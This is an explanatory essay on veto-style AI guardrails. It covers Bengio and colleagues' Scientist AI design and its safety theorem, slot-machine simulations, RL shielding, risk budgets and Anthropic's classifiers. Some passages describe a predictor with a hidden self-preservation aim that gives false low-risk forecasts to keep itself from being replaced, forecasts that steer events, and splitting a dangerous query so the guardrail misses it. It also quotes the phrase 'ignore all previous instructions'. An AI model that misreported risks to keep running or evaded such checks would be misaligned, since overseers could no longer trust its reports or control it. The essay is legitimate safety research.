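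The objection goes beyond computing power, because even if a network contains the right theory, people have to find out whether that theory implies harm. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it has worked out about things that nobody observes directly. A network could contain the information that the old program will crash and still answer "no" to the question about an outage. If the harm estimates are wrong in this way, having the right theory in the cautious set doesn't help. The 2026 design tries to reduce the problem by having the predictor express its explanations as statements in ordinary language, but Bengio and colleagues say this solves it only partly.

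Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a guardrail doesn't need a full solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In his account, with enough data and computing power, people could trust what the predictor states with high confidence, even though it might not reveal all its latent knowledge. If the predictor has low confidence about whether an action is harmful, the guardrail should block the action. Because future harm is rarely certain either way, Bengio would ask the predictor about the probability of harm. For example, "The posterior probability of an outage is between 3% and 4%" is either true or false, and a predictor with enough computing power could determine which with high confidence.

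This addresses uncertainty from limited computing, but not disagreement among the theories. That statement is true for the reminder server, so the predictor could confirm it with complete confidence. The hospital would then install the patch, even though under theory 3 the patch has a 60% chance of causing an outage.

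## What a strict threshold prevents and what it costs

A hospital that doubts its forecasts can lower the threshold C. If it uses a cautious set, it can also lower α so that the set includes more theories. Both changes block more harmful actions, but also more harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in their 2024 simulation of exploding slot machines, which is small enough for a computer to calculate the true risk of every action.

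### The exploding slot machines

In each episode an agent faces ten arms. Every arm has ten features, each randomly switched on or off, and the agent can see which are on. An arm's average reward is the number of its active features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent starts by treating the theories as equally likely and updates its beliefs after every pull.

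The machine explodes, and the episode ends, if a single reward exceeds a limit. The researchers set the limit at the average reward they expected from the best of the ten arms, which works out at about 4. If nothing explodes, the episode can last for 25 pulls. The true risk of an arm follows from its average reward:

| Average reward of the arm | Chance of an explosion per pull | Chance over 25 pulls |
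|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.1% | about 3% |
| 2 | about 2% | about 40% |
| 3 | about 15% | about 98% |
| 4 | about 50% | almost 100% |

The agent favours arms with a high expected reward but doesn't always pick the best one. If one arm's expected reward is two points higher than another's, the agent is 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

The researchers compared four kinds of veto over 10,000 episodes, at several values of C. One is given the hidden list, so it can calculate the exact risk. The other three have to estimate it from the rewards so far.

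| Veto | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | Almost none at small C, many at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | None at small C, many at larger C | Generally lower than with the truth |
| Cautious set, α close to 1 | Many, because it rarely blocks anything | Higher up to a point, but lower again at C = 10% because early explosions cut episodes short |
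| Cautious set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
| Cautious set, α close to 0 | Few | Low, even at larger C |
| Theory with the largest posterior × harm | Few | Low |

The cautious set did not clearly beat the plain average at any α. With an intermediate α, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse. With a small α, it prevented explosions mainly by blocking pulls.

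The reason is that α has to be very small. For a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires an α below 0.001%, and at that level all 1,024 theories are in the set at the start. Under one of them, every feature adds to the reward, so the veto treats each arm as if all its active features did. At C = 10%, it therefore allows only arms with at most two active features. In 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms has so few, and the episode ends before the first pull. At C = 1%, this happens in 90% of episodes. A veto that uses the average at C = 10% allows arms with up to four active features and blocks all ten arms at the start in only about 1% of episodes.

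Bengio and colleagues also let the agent pull arms at random for 10,000 episodes, without a veto or explosions, to check how often the highest estimate in the cautious set was too high. The theorem guarantees that this happens at least 1 − 1,024α of the time. This minimum is 90% at α = 0.01% and falls to zero at about α = 0.1%.

For larger α the measured frequency was far above this guarantee, but the overestimates were mostly for the less dangerous arms, and overestimating a risk of 0.1% protects nobody. When an arm's true risk was 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate. A hospital that checked only how often its estimates were too high could easily miss that they were too low for the worst patches.

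The simulation probably makes vetoes look safer than they would be with a capable agent. The simulated agent favors high rewards, which are dangerous, but it doesn't search for arms whose risk the veto underestimates. It also has the same beliefs as the predictor, so it has no information that the predictor lacks.

### Why caution can persist

The excess caution may not wear off as data come in, because a blocked action produces no data. In the simulation, the agent can learn something about a blocked arm by pulling an allowed arm that shares some of its features. But if no allowed arm has feature 7, the agent can never learn whether feature 7 yields reward, and the veto will keep treating it as a possible danger.

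Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may label harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with any amount of data. For the hospital, one such theory is "the server fails the first time anyone removes a function". If nobody has ever removed one, all the hospital's records fit this theory.

Such a theory can also have a substantial prior, because it is short. If its description is ten bits longer than the true theory's, its prior is about a thousandth as large, and the hospital's records never change the odds between them. A cautious set with α = 0.01% can keep the theory forever, and the veto then blocks every patch that removes a function. The average is less affected, because the theory adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the estimated risk. That addition alone can exceed a veto threshold of 0.05%, but not one of 1%.

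To get out of this situation, the hospital needs evidence gathered without going through the veto. Engineers could remove the function on a copy of the server, or someone the hospital already trusts could remove it on the real one.

### Learning from a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest exploring the second option. They cite *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, in which Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealized agent that learns from a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe.

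In this design, the agent ranks its theories by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case reward across those theories is highest, without a separate veto. For the three theories about the reminder server, whose posteriors were 70%, 25% and 5%, the agent keeps the first two if β is 90% and all three if β is 96%.

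An agent like this avoids anything new, so it needs a rule for when to let the mentor act. It samples one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were true. If that exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the next action, so the agent defers more often when the mentor might do much better. The mentor also takes over if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

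The mentor's actions provide evidence that the agent would be too cautious to gather itself. If a programmer removes a function and the server keeps running, that refutes the theory that the server fails the first time someone removes a function, and the agent can then remove functions too.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the expected reward of the agent's policy eventually approaches or exceeds that of the mentor's policy, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event in a chosen complexity class, the designers can set β high enough that the agent almost certainly never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. Unlike with a veto, the designers don't have to describe the event in advance.

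This result covers only events that happen for the first time. The hospital's programmers have surely crashed the booking server before, so the result doesn't cover the next crash. It suits harms without precedent much better, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. It also holds only if the true theories of the world and of the mentor are on the agent's lists, and the exact calculation is intractable. A hospital can't work out from the limits on reward and deferral how many times its programmers would have to step in before the agent could work alone.

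A mentor, who chooses actions, does a different job from a supervisor, who approves them. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never stumble into it themselves. A programmer trusted to write a safe patch may therefore still approve a dangerous one, which is a problem for any veto that falls back on human approval.

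Some agents will have no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that, in each new case, either abstains, for a reward of zero, or carries out a policy it already has. The reward for acting has an upper limit but can be arbitrarily negative. The algorithm acts only inside a trusted region, and only where the evidence doesn't already establish harm. It can learn from few cases because the setting assumes that similar cases have similar rewards. If the cases are also drawn independently from one source, the average loss per round compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. But the setting also assumes that abstaining is harmless, which isn't true when it means leaving a security hole in a hospital's server.

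### Small risks over many actions

At C = 10%, the veto with perfect forecasts still allowed many explosions because it applied the threshold to one pull at a time. An arm with an average reward of 2 has about a 2% risk of explosion per pull, well under the threshold, but over 25 pulls the chance of an explosion is about 40%.

If every one of n actions carries a risk p, given that no harm has happened so far, the chance of at least one harm is

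1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per action | Number of actions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% |

The first row is the worst case that Bengio and colleagues give for their simulation at C = 10%. The last row matters more for a hospital, because an agent making 1,000 changes a year needs a threshold of about 1 in 100,000 per change to keep the yearly risk at 1%. Patch C's risk of 0.6% would be 600 times that threshold.

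These figures assume that every action is right at the threshold. Most patches would be far below it, so the real total would be lower. The total is also lower if the actions share the same uncertainty. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an old program makes each of 25 similar patches 60% likely to cause an outage. Otherwise, each patch has a 0.1% risk. The forecast for the first patch is then 3.1%. If the 25 risks were independent, the chance of at least one outage would be 54%. But these patches are either all dangerous or all fairly safe, so the chance is about 7%. If the first few cause no outage, the forecasts for the rest drop sharply.

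A threshold of 1 in 100,000 also removes much of the advantage that averaging has over the cautious set. A single theory with a posterior of 0.002% can then block an action by predicting harm with certainty, even if every other theory predicts none. Such a theory will exist for almost any change to a server.

Risks can also build on one another. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mental-health chatbot that harms a user gradually over many replies. Each reply makes the user slightly more vulnerable but might not look dangerous on its own.

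The relative threshold handles this badly, because the background risk rises with every reply. Suppose the user's risk of severe harm starts at 1 in a million and every reply multiplies the odds by 1.6, which is just within the limit for L = 0.5. After 20 replies the risk is 1.2%, about 12,000 times the starting risk, and the veto has allowed all of them. An absolute threshold of 1% would have blocked the twentieth reply.

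The absolute threshold works for the chatbot because the earlier replies have changed the user's condition, and the forecast for the next reply includes that change. It does not help with the slot machine, where escaping harm by luck on one pull doesn't change the forecast for the next. Even for the chatbot, the threshold works this way only if the predictor is given the earlier replies. In the 2026 design, the predictor has no memory between questions, and including the history of past questions is optional.

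### A separate limit on the total

For these reasons the 2026 paper has a second limit, A_safe, which applies to the whole period of use. It compares the guarded system with one that always abstains:

log-odds(H with the guarded system) − log-odds(H if it always abstains) ≤ A_safe.

People have to choose A_safe, just as they choose L. But as Bengio and colleagues state, keeping every action below L doesn't ensure that the total stays below A_safe. Many releases that are each acceptable could together have a large effect, so developers have to check or assume that the total stays below A_safe for each harm event and each way of using the system.

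More accurate forecasts don't remove this requirement. The paper includes a simple fallback argument that, with enough computing power, the system becomes as safe as one guarded by the ideal posterior. This helps only if the system guarded by the ideal posterior stays within A_safe. If it doesn't, the ideal posterior is itself a dangerous predictor under the paper's definition.

Lowering A_safe reduces the harm that an acceptable predictor may cause, but more predictors then count as dangerous, which can weaken the paper's bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous one. The paper describes this trade-off but does not resolve it.

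To enforce A_safe, developers first need to know how the effects of single actions combine. For a system that will perform a limited number of actions, they could then divide A_safe among those actions, most simply by giving each the same limit. If the rises in log-odds added up, an A_safe of 0.5 spread over 1,000 actions would allow each action a rise of 0.0005. Where the background risk is 10%, an action could then raise that risk by at most 0.0045 percentage points. A predictor is unlikely to be able to tell such an action from one with twice the effect.

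The paper also suggests a running budget. Suppose the hospital accepts a total risk of 1% a year and subtracts the forecast risk of each patch it installs. Together, 990 routine changes with a risk of 0.0001% each use up about 0.1%. The hospital can then install patch C, at 0.6%, which a fixed limit of 0.001% would have blocked. If the forecasts are right, the chance of an outage over the year is still at most 1%.

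A running budget seems clearly better than a fixed limit when most actions are nearly harmless, but it makes the order of the actions matter. A risky patch in January may leave too little of the budget for an emergency in December. The hospital could start a new budget every month, but twelve monthly budgets of 1% allow a total risk of about 11% a year. Bengio and colleagues mention resets, running totals and thresholds that change over time, but leave them all to future work.

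### Shields in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have worked on a similar problem under the name shielding. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. It relies on a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compares the main kinds of shield. A classical shield blocks every action that could eventually lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Checking one action at a time is enough, because any sequence of steps with no risk has no risk overall. The shield also never interferes with an agent that is already perfectly safe. But where almost every action carries some tiny risk, it may block most of them.

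Probabilistic shields, which Jansen and colleagues presented in 2020, are more permissive. They allow an action unless its risk is more than a chosen multiple of the lowest risk the agent could still achieve. When risks are small, this is close to the relative rule in the 2026 paper. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) reported that such shields maintained probabilistic safety measures while an agent was learning and improved on the state of the art in safe reinforcement learning.

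Heck and colleagues point out that these shields still do not guarantee that the total risk stays within the limit. An agent can exceed the limit by taking two actions that the shield allows. Whether the second action is acceptable depends on whether the agent has already taken the first, and the shield does not keep track of that.

They also prove that no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. In a hospital version of their example, a coin toss decides whether the agent will face situation 1 or situation 2. Each situation offers a safe action and one that is certain to cause harm, and the hospital accepts a total risk of 50%. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one of the situations is therefore acceptable, but one that would take it in both is not. When the shield sees an agent about to take the harmful action in situation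 1, it can't know what the agent would have done in situation 2, so it can't tell whether the agent is acceptable.

The shield therefore has to make an assumption about the situations it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues developed several versions:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible elsewhere. It keeps track of the risk the agent has already taken and, once this exceeds the limit, allows only the safest actions. In their experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weak. In the example it would allow the harmful action in both situations.
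- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the agent's other choices. It does keep the total within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed only the actions that a classical shield would have allowed.
- A saturated shield decides in advance which risks to accept, for example the harmful action in situation 1 but never in situation 2. It allows as much as it can without breaking the limit.

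Shields that approach the saturated kind can be built from logs of past behaviour or while the agent is running. Those built during operation were guaranteed to be safe and were significantly more permissive than the alternatives, but a permissive shield may need a very large number of recorded histories.

A hospital's running budget is safe in the same sense if the forecasts are right, but it is stricter than necessary. In the coin-toss example, it would block the harmful action in both situations, because a risk of 100% exceeds a budget of 50%. The theorem implies that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, even with a perfect model.

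Most of this work assumes that the shield's model is correct, like the model used by the cheating veto in the slot-machine simulation. Bengio and colleagues say the main difference is that their own bounds don't need the true model. Shielding researchers have begun to drop the assumption too. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned model, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields to agents that learn from recorded data.

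*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) deals with uncertainty about the current state, such as noisy sensor readings. Its shield shifts the agent's choices towards actions that are probably safe, instead of rejecting actions. The shield is differentiable, so the agent's training can take it into account. This guarantees that learning will converge, a guarantee that shields that reject actions lack. But bringing the veto into training is a disadvantage if the agent might exploit errors in the predictor.

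### Margins for error in the forecasts

The calculations so far have mostly treated the forecasts as correct. To allow for errors, the hospital can block at a lower threshold, such as 4% instead of 5%. Bengio and colleagues also advise abstaining when the error may be large.

With a threshold of 0.001%, adding a margin of one percentage point to each forecast would block everything. Errors in forecasts of rare events are often easier to express as a factor. If forecasts for routine patches may be too low by a factor of 1.5, the hospital can treat patch C's 0.6% as 0.9% and install it under its 1% threshold. If the patch involves the old billing program, where forecasts may be too low by a factor of 5, the hospital should treat the same 0.6% as 3% and block the patch. This blocks far fewer useful patches than lowering the threshold for every patch, but the hospital has to know where its predictor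 is unreliable.

The margin may also fail, because in the 2026 paper the error stays within it only with a certain probability. If that probability is 99% for each forecast, about 10 forecasts in 1,000 will be off by more than the margin, and an agent that searches for weak points may propose the actions those forecasts cover.

Small forecasting errors add up just as small risks do. If every forecast is too low by 0.001 percentage points, the total risk of 1,000 actions is one percentage point higher than forecast, which is the hospital's entire risk budget for the year. Nobody could detect such an error by counting outages. To be 95% confident that the risk per patch is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would have to install about 300,000 patches without an outage, which would take 300 years at 1,000 patches a year.

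## Whether the predictor itself can be trusted

The errors discussed so far have mostly been accidents. Suppose instead that the hospital's predictor has an aim of its own, such as staying in use. It doesn't propose patches, but the harness installs those it gives a probability of harm below 1% and rejects the rest. The predictor could forecast honestly for almost every patch and give a false 0.1% to the few that would make it harder to replace, such as one that deletes its predecessor's backup. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss this, and a stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because the predictor also supplies the estimate that is compared with the threshold.

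A predictor could pick up such an aim in training. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes two ways current AI systems do so. They absorb goals from the people whose text they learn to imitate. Developers then reward them for results, and after training the systems keep behaving as if the rewards were still coming. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues is meant to remove both causes.

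### Claims and facts in the training data

In this design, software labels every training record as a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven statements count as facts. Everything else is a communication act, which records who said something, where and when. An example is a vendor's manual stating in 2019 that no program uses a certain function.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on this text would learn to repeat the claim, and more copies would make the problem worse. With labelled records, more copies only give the predictor more information about the people who make the claim.

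Labels alone wouldn't teach the predictor to estimate what is true, because nearly all records outside science are communication acts. The design therefore adds a component, the Explainer, which proposes explanations for each record. If the record is "the manual states x", one of the explanations has to be "x is true". The predictor assigns probabilities to the explanations, and training adjusts these according to how well the explanations account for the records. This trains the predictor to estimate whether x is true even if nobody has ever measured it.

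Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to give true explanations more probability because they account for more of the evidence. For example, if no program uses the function, that single fact explains what the manual and the engineers' notes say, and why another hospital that removed the function hasn't complained. They treat this as an assumption that still needs testing, and experiments on ordinary language models only partly support it.

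In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, while smaller models favoured neither solution. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%, except with one false rule of a different kind. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that a model's ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true does not improve steadily during training.

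A consistent error is the more worrying kind for the hospital, because ten documents that copied one mistaken manual appear to confirm it independently. The dates and sources in the labels might show that all ten drew on the same manual, but Krestnikov's models had no such labels.

The labelling must also distinguish "the server was up" from "the monitor reported that the server was up", since the monitor may be broken.

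The full design starts from a randomly initialized network, so a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing language model would lack part of this protection.

### No reward for consequences

The training data stay fixed throughout a training run, and the training loss is zero only if the predictor's answers match the posterior on every question. Training may move the predictor's answer on whether patch D would take the server down towards the posterior's, but it must not reward the predictor because its earlier answers led to fewer outages.

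This rule excludes some things that a sensible hospital might want to do, such as trying two versions of the predictor for a month each and keeping the one with fewer outages. That would be selecting for consequences. The winner might be the better forecaster, or it might have prevented outages in some way that nobody intended. Fornasiere and colleagues also point out that a classifier trained to give one class double weight has a preference. Under this definition, developers can't make the predictor cautious by training it to treat a missed harm as worse than a false alarm, so they have to make the guardrail cautious through its threshold.

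The predictor's answers can affect events when people act on them, and it could exploit this. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026) gives the example of a footballer who has to predict the result of his own match. He can be right by predicting that his team will lose and then throwing the game. A predictor rewarded during training for accuracy on live events would have a similar incentive to make its predictions come true.

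Fornasiere and colleagues propose to remedy this by asking only hypothetical questions in training, such as "If you answered 30%, how likely would the event be?", with many values in place of 30%. The question fixes the answer, so the predictor gains nothing by choosing one that brings the event about. They say that evaluating such hypotheticals accurately is still an open problem.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

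When the system is in use, the code around the predictor should release a forecast q only if it stays correct once people know about it:

q = P(event if the system releases q).

Sometimes no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. Suppose a hospital's engineers add a spare server whenever the forecast risk of an outage is 10% or more, which cuts the actual risk from 20% to 1%. Any forecast below 10% is too low, and any other forecast is too high. Bengio and colleagues would then release a forecast whose error is about as small as possible. Here that forecast is 10%, which is nine points too high.

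At other times, many numbers satisfy the equation, and accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk, in which a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, except that it never falls below 25% or rises above 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor that aimed to get the marker to +10 could do so with only accurate forecasts, by giving 75% whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. This would take 20 steps on average.

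A property called consequence-invariance is meant to rule this out. Take any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers after the relabelling as before. In the random walk, left and right are interchangeable, so the forecasts of a step to the right must satisfy

forecast at position z = 1 − forecast at position −z.

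A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at +5 must therefore forecast 25% at −5. The predictor that steers towards +10 forecasts 75% at both positions, so it is not consequence-invariant.

Steering towards 0 passes this test because it looks the same in a mirror. The mirror condition alone also allows a predictor to pull the marker towards +10 from anywhere on the right and towards −10 from anywhere on the left. A marker that had drifted to +3 would then reach +10 before −10 about 98% of the time. More symmetry gives more protection. In another version of the example, the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, so all positions are interchangeable and a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

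The possible outcomes for a hospital server are much less symmetric. Given the past, the server is far more likely to stay up than to go down, so relabelling can't simply swap the two outcomes. A predictor might be biased towards an outage and still pass the test.

Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have the property, but not every predictor it produces, since a half-trained network makes lopsided errors and would almost certainly lack it. The training process must treat a predictor that steers towards +10 exactly as it treats a mirror-image predictor that steers towards −10. This removes a reason for a predictor to acquire such an aim, but a predictor could still acquire one by chance.

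### The theorem

The main theorem of the 2026 paper bounds that chance. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the log-odds of the harm event by more than the limit on total risk allows. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss. At each level of loss, some share of the randomly initialized networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these shares. Training may increase the share at a given level, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it does so. After any number of training steps,

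P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Here is an invented example with two levels of loss:

| Training loss | Dangerous before training | Dangerous after training | Chance that training ends at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 in a million | 10 in a million | 10% |
| Low | 1 in a million | 50 in a million | 90% |

R_shell is 2 in a million and C_bad is 50, so the bound is 100 in a million. The actual chance is 46 in a million.

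The proof is short. At every level, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before, which is at most R_shell. The overall chance is an average of the shares after training, weighted by how often training ends at each level, so it can't exceed the largest of those shares.

This argument would work for any object that a random process modifies, so the theorem is more reassuring the smaller the two numbers are. If C_bad were 500,000 in the example, the bound would be 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows by algebra from the assumed limit on C_bad, and that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

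Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors on particular questions. Suppose the predictor could face a billion questions, and 10,000 of them matter for some harm. If its errors pointed in a random direction, those 10,000 questions would account for 0.001% of the total squared error on average. By a formula in the paper's appendix, the chance that they account for even 1% is below 10 to the power of −12 million. But a network answers all its questions with the same weights, so its errors don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail if training hardly penalizes the errors that matter for harm. They therefore require that a minimum share of training go to questions about harm.

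Another difficulty is that R_shell is a maximum over all levels of loss, including those of networks that have learned nothing. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting a network near 50% on every question, so that it is far from predicting that any action is harmless. This works with an absolute threshold. But under the relative rule, a network that predicts 50% for everything predicts no rise in risk from any action, so the veto blocks nothing. If the agent would do serious harm without a veto, nearly all such untrained networks are dangerous, R_shell is close to 100%, and the theorem guarantees nothing. A more detailed bound in the appendix avoids this problem by treating each level separately, so untrained networks affect the bound only if training ends among them.

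The argument for a small C_bad is that training has no signal that distinguishes dangerous predictors from harmless ones with the same loss. Training could still favour the dangerous ones by accident, for example if they had larger gradients. Bengio and colleagues propose using a stand-in for the dangerous group and checking whether, among networks with equal loss, gradients and similar quantities predict which ones belong to it.

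They also propose that red teams search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Randomly initialized networks almost never forecast well, so nobody can measure what share of low-loss networks are dangerous just by drawing networks at random.

### Ten thousand errors with one cause

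In the paper's chatbot example, the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors across 100 users, and 1 in 100 predictors makes any given error. The share of predictors that make all of them depends on what the errors have in common:

| What causes the errors | Share of predictors that make all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A separate cause for each reply | 10 to the power of −20,000 |
| One cause for each user | 10 to the power of −200 |
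| One cause for all replies | 1 in 100 |

It is quite plausible that the predictor's errors share a single cause. A predictor that has not learned that agreeing with a delusional person can harm them will misjudge every reply that agrees with such a person. A hidden aim, such as keeping users talking, could also account for every error.

The theorem still holds if the errors share a cause, because R_shell is the actual share of dangerous predictors, however their errors arise. But the figure of 10^−20,000 is then no evidence that R_shell is small. Whether it is small depends on how common such shared causes are among predictors with the same loss, and counting the errors doesn't measure that.

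Bengio and colleagues reply that a systematic misunderstanding would conflict with other things the predictor has learned. A predictor that misjudged what harms a delusional person would tend to contradict itself when asked the same question in different words during training, and training penalizes contradictions. This penalty should catch errors that lead to contradictions, but Krestnikov's results suggest that it may work less well when the errors are consistent with each other.

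### Hidden knowledge and hidden goals

A network may also have learned that an action is harmful without reporting it. Getting it to report what it has learned is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the original 2021 version, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, an AI system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that such a predictor doesn't necessarily reveal what is actually happening if someone can tamper with the cameras.

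*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two ways a network might answer questions about what is out of view. A "direct translator" reports what the network represents. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers whenever the judge is right, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Good behaviour during training therefore can't prove that a predictor is honest. Ward also co-authored the paper on the 2026 design, whose safety argument is compatible with this result because it claims only that a dangerous predictor is improbable.

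The design partly addresses this by making the predictor calculate with explanations that people can read. Suppose it gives a probability of 90% to "an old program uses this function" and of 80% to "the server goes down if the patch removes a function that a program uses". The chance of an outage is then at least 72%, so a forecast of 0.1% would be inconsistent, and training penalizes such inconsistencies. To understate the danger consistently, the predictor would also have to give a false probability for one of the two statements, and then for other questions that bear on it.

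This protects the slow forecasts better than the quick ones, because only the slow ones go through stated explanations. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network could hold beliefs that no sentence expresses.

They also consider a worse case, in which a goal-directed process inside the network gives coherent explanations almost everywhere and lies only about questions that matter for safety. They argue that the process would either show up in the explanations or have to keep up a pattern of errors that raises the training loss. But the loss is an average, so it barely changes if 10,000 of a billion equally weighted questions get badly wrong answers. Giving more weight to questions about harm helps, but most of those questions may concern ordinary harms that the process has no reason to lie about. The defence then depends on such processes being rare to begin with and on training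 not favouring them, which again means a small R_shell and a small C_bad.

### Whether a predictor is an agent anyway

Some critics think the distinction between predictors and agents is too sharp. A network that rates chess moves is a classifier as long as people only read the ratings, but the same network becomes a chess player once somebody always plays its top-rated move. Calling its outputs "predictions" therefore doesn't make it safe.

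Defenders of the distinction reply that what matters is how training selected the outputs. If training selected them for their effects, they will change when people's reactions change. Suppose the hospital raises its threshold from 1% to 7%. A predictor that aimed to get patch D installed would have had to forecast less than 1% under the old threshold, but could now give its actual estimate of 6%. A predictor without that aim would forecast 6% both times. Trying different thresholds could therefore expose a crude hidden aim, though a predictor that recognized the test could keep giving the same false forecast.

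This is a good reply about the network but not about the chess player, which does pursue a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if its predictor isn't. The chess objection is also weaker against a veto, because the predictor isn't used to choose the action with the best forecast.

Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio compares the predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. The comparison fits the predictor's aims well but its influence less well. A weather model can't change the weather, but a guardrail's forecasts determine which patches the hospital installs, so a hidden preference would do more damage in a guardrail.

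Critics also doubt that a system without goals can keep up with agents, which learn by trying things out. If training without rewarding results takes far more computation to reach the same ability, few companies will choose it, and the larger training run might make hidden goals more likely. Bengio and colleagues answer that the surrounding code can run searches, query databases and use other tools, while the predictor only takes in the results. They would allow tool use only to reduce the predictor's error on the current question. This could give the predictor much of the information it needs, but a guardrail has to match the strongest agents, and nobody has yet shown that such a system would.

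### What the guarantee leaves out

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the system withholds it. A user might instead ask about each step separately, in words that sound harmless. A hostile agent could search for gaps in the same way, and the theorem doesn't cover such searches.

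The labels should give some protection against simpler attacks. If a patch comes with a note that reads "ignore all previous instructions", the predictor treats the note as something somebody wrote, not as an order. But an attacker who could corrupt the labelling software might get false claims labelled as facts in the data.

The theorem doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, such as the program that asks it for the best way to keep the security hole closed and then carries out the answer. In its statement on the 2026 paper, LawZero describes accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That may be true of hidden goals inside the predictor, but more accurate forecasts would make an agent like this one more capable. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave systems in which several interact to future work.

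The 2026 paper measures danger by the posterior's probabilities, not by what actually happens. If the data contain nothing about the old billing program, a predictor with no hidden aim can match the posterior exactly and still let patch D through with an estimated 0.1% probability of harm. Under the theorem, this doesn't count as an error by the predictor.

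## Vetoes in current AI systems

AI companies already use one model to block the answers or actions of another. The blocking models are ordinary language models or small classifiers that flag forbidden content or unauthorized actions. They output a yes or no, or a score that nobody has checked against how often harm occurs, and nobody has proved anything about their goals. But unlike Scientist AI, they are in use, so people can count their mistakes.

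### A classifier that checks answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the version described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked the user's messages and another checked the model's replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what is permitted and forbidden. The constitution defines harm in ordinary language, as Bengio wanted, but the classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled examples, which he warned against.

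*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each reply together with the message that prompted it, while the model is still writing. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. If the score is high, a second classifier, fine-tuned from a small language model, also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-block rate was probably lower.

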